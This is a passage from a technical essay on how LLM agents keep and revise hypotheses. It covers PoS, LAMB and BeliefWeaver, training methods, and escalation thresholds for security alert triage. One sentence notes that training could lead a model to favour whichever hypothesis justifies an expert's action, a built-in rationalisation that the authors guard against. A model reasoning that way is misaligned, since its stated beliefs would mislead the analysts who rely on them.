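An agent that correctly updated a probability distribution over its hypotheses by Bayes' rule would never need to reread its old reasoning, because the distribution would contain everything that mattered. Language models don't compute such a distribution reliably, so researchers have built substitutes.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, have the model keep a written one, in a system they call PoS (Progression of States). Instead of its full history, the agent works from a record with four parts:

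B = (W, G, Δᴱ, Δᴬ)

W is the current picture of the world. It lists the things involved, their condition and how they are connected, each with a source and a confidence level. G is the goal. Δᴱ lists what the agent still needs to find out, which in the constructed case would include "who created the task". Δᴬ lists what it still needs to do. After every action the agent drafts an update, and a second model call, the *Belief Sentinel*, checks it for internal contradictions and conflicts with the evidence. The agent then decides what to correct.

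PoS also checks whether the agent is getting anywhere. Over the last few steps it measures P, the share of open gaps that have stayed open, S, the share of steps without progress, and R, how often the same picture of the world recurs. It combines them into a health score:

H = 1 − max[P × max(S, R)]

where the outer maximum compares the two kinds of gap. Suppose one question has stayed open throughout (P = 1), three of the last four steps made no progress (S = 0.75) and the picture recurred in half of them (R = 0.5). Then H is 0.25. When the score falls below a threshold, PoS classifies the problem as standing still, going round in circles or drifting, and restricts the next action accordingly. If the open question is about information, the next action has to seek evidence that would distinguish the possible answers. That is the search the agent in the constructed case never ran.

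The table shows how many of 103 cloud faults each version diagnosed correctly, converted from the published percentages. The faults come from the same benchmark as Lu and colleagues' 57 incidents, but the scoring differs.

| Version | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with its full history | 25 | 38 | 33 |
| Best of four other memory methods | 29 | 43 | 42 |
| PoS | 40 | 53 | 51 |
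| PoS without the Sentinel's consistency check | 32 | 50 | 49 |
| PoS without detection of stalls | 35 | 48 | 44 |

The gains are consistent and extend to medical diagnosis, where PoS beat the ordinary agent by 5 to 6 percentage points with each model. But on the cloud faults with Qwen, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. The agent within PoS used about a fifth fewer tokens than the ordinary agent, and the extra tokens went to maintaining and checking the record.

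The health score detects whether an agent is stuck, not whether it is wrong. If the agent in the constructed case wrote "Confirmed: backup job 4471" and closed its only open question, P would drop to zero and H would rise to 1, a perfect score. For diagnostic tasks, PoS counts a step as progress when the agent's confidence changes by more than a small amount, so growing confidence in a wrong hypothesis also counts. On the cloud faults, Kimi-K3 got stuck in 74% of cases and GLM-5.3 in 53%, yet Kimi-K3 diagnosed slightly more faults correctly.

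The Sentinel might do better on some of the case's other errors. It should flag the claim that an administrator set up the job from their own desk, because no record supports it. It would probably not flag the forged entry, because that entry matches the log exactly.

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores alternative hypotheses as vectors instead of text, because a written summary has limited room and each rewrite can drop a plausible explanation. It keeps one vector for what all the hypotheses have in common and eight more, each with a weight, for how they differ. Together they take up only 12 tokens of the model's input, however long the task has lasted.

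Keeping hypotheses separate preserves information that averaging them would lose. Ding and colleagues give the example of a mug that is either in the cabinet or in the sink, with equal probability. If a system stores only a 50% probability for each place and treats the two as independent, it assigns a 25% chance to the mug being in both places and 25% to its being in neither. Storing two hypotheses, one with the mug in the cabinet and one with it in the sink, rules out these impossible cases. An investigator has the same problem when a log entry may be genuine or forged and an account may be controlled by its owner or by an intruder, because only some combinations make sense.

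After every action, LAMB calculates how well each hypothesis i predicted the result r, compared with the average over all hypotheses:

εᵢ = log P(r | i) − average of log P(r | j) over all j

The difference between two of these scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the administrator example, a thorough search has a 98% chance of finding nothing if the activity is harmless and a 40% chance if it is an attack. With only those two hypotheses, the scores would be +0.45 and −0.45, and their difference of 0.90 corresponds to the ratio of about 2.5 calculated earlier. An empty result would therefore get the right weight if the predicted probabilities were accurate.

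Instead of multiplying the odds by this ratio, LAMB feeds the scores into a trained network that updates the vectors, and another trained component then computes new weights. These weights aren't guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule. The eight vectors also don't have to correspond to eight explanations that a person would recognise, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that they do.

In a simulated household, LAMB completed 92.5% of 200 tasks within 30 actions, compared with 88.0% for the best comparable trained system. The gain was larger on simulated science experiments (83.5% against 61.5%). Removing the eight vectors that keep alternative hypotheses separate lowered household success within 50 actions from 95.5% to 90.5%, so they helped, but LAMB still did well without them. PABU, a summary-based system, used 20% of its actions to repeat something that had just failed without fixing the cause,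 while LAMB never did this.

None of these tasks resembles an investigation, and training LAMB requires a simulator that provides the true state of the world at every step. Security teams can create this data by staging attacks in a test network, but they don't have it for real intrusions. An analyst also can't read a vector to see which explanation the agent favoured.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state also restores the plan that misled it. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with BeliefWeaver, a system for command-line tasks. When BeliefWeaver undoes a failed attempt, it restores the files but keeps a graph of its hypotheses, actions and their results. Each hypothesis is a possible cause of the failure, stored with the evidence that would test it. A failed attempt lowers the priority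 of the hypothesis it tested and can change the priority of related ones.

Before acting on a hypothesis, BeliefWeaver runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the environment, and a judge compares the result with what the hypothesis predicted. Only a hypothesis whose prediction was consistent with the result may guide the next attempt. Among those that qualify, the system picks the one with the highest score:

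score = b − λℓ

Here b is the current belief that the hypothesis is worth pursuing, ℓ is 1 if the last attempt on it failed and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

On 113 tasks from three benchmarks, BeliefWeaver raised the average final score by 5.1 percentage points over an agent that simply continued. It suits command-line tasks because a test can show whether a repair worked. Investigations seldom have such a test, and passing the gate is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than it seems, because the same result can fit several hypotheses. For example, the prediction "The application log will mention a backup job" can hold under both the backup hypothesis and the intruder hypothesis. A gate for investigations would have to measure how much less likely the result was under the rival explanation. BeliefWeaver also computes each belief separately, so two incompatible explanations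 can both score highly.

### Training a model to revise or to hold back

The remedies above don't change the model itself, though LAMB adds trained parts around it. Training could change the model's tendency to commit to early hypotheses. In the experiments described earlier, training with worked reasoning and penalizing early confidence both helped, but training on artificially planted errors did not.

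In BeliefWeaver, a large "teacher" model normally generates the diagnostic commands and judges their results. Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to do this instead, first by having it imitate the teacher's answers. They then let the small model do the work while the teacher answered the same requests in the background, and trained the small model further on those answers. The small model therefore learned from situations caused by its own mistakes, which rarely appear in the teacher's runs. It scored 9.8 points above the ordinary agent and cut the estimated cost of the large model by 54.8%. It learned to test hypotheses, but fixed rules still decided when to abandon one.

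Another approach trains the hypotheses directly instead of rewarding only the final action. LAMB learns to predict the true state of the simulated world as well as the next step. Without that part of the training, its success within 30 actions fell from 92.5% to 86.5%. Ding and colleagues also prevent the training on expert actions from adjusting the weights on the hypotheses, because the model could otherwise learn to favour whichever hypothesis made the expert's action look right. That would build a form of rationalisation into its memory. Luo and colleagues describe a related method, T³, which cuts off training runs once the agent's beliefs have drifted too far from the truth. This keeps the model from learning from unproductive searches but gives it no practice in recovering from them.

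A model can also learn to withhold an answer. In triage, the natural way to do so is to escalate. If p is the probability of an attack, an agent that minimises expected cost should escalate when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

where C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_missed that of a missed attack. Suppose a missed attack costs 20 times as much. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. The administrator's login, at odds of 18:1 and a 5.3% chance of an attack, should go to an analyst. After a thorough search for copied passwords and disabled logging finds nothing, the chance is about 2%, and the agent can close the alert.

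A score that counts only right and wrong verdicts treats both errors as equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. A model trained on that score should close the login alert at once, and would still close it at the 45% that came from counting its own conclusion as a clue. Kalai and colleagues describe the same kind of reward for guessing. AIDA's instructions instead account for the unequal harm of the two errors, but only approximately, because some alerts meet neither of its two standards of evidence. The Judge must still decide those alerts in the third round.

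Training with unequal penalties would need reliable records of missed attacks, but ordinary operations produce few because closed alerts often get no further review. A security team could collect them by having analysts reopen a random sample of the alerts its agent has closed. If one closed alert in 500 hid an attack, the team would need to reopen about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding a missed attack.
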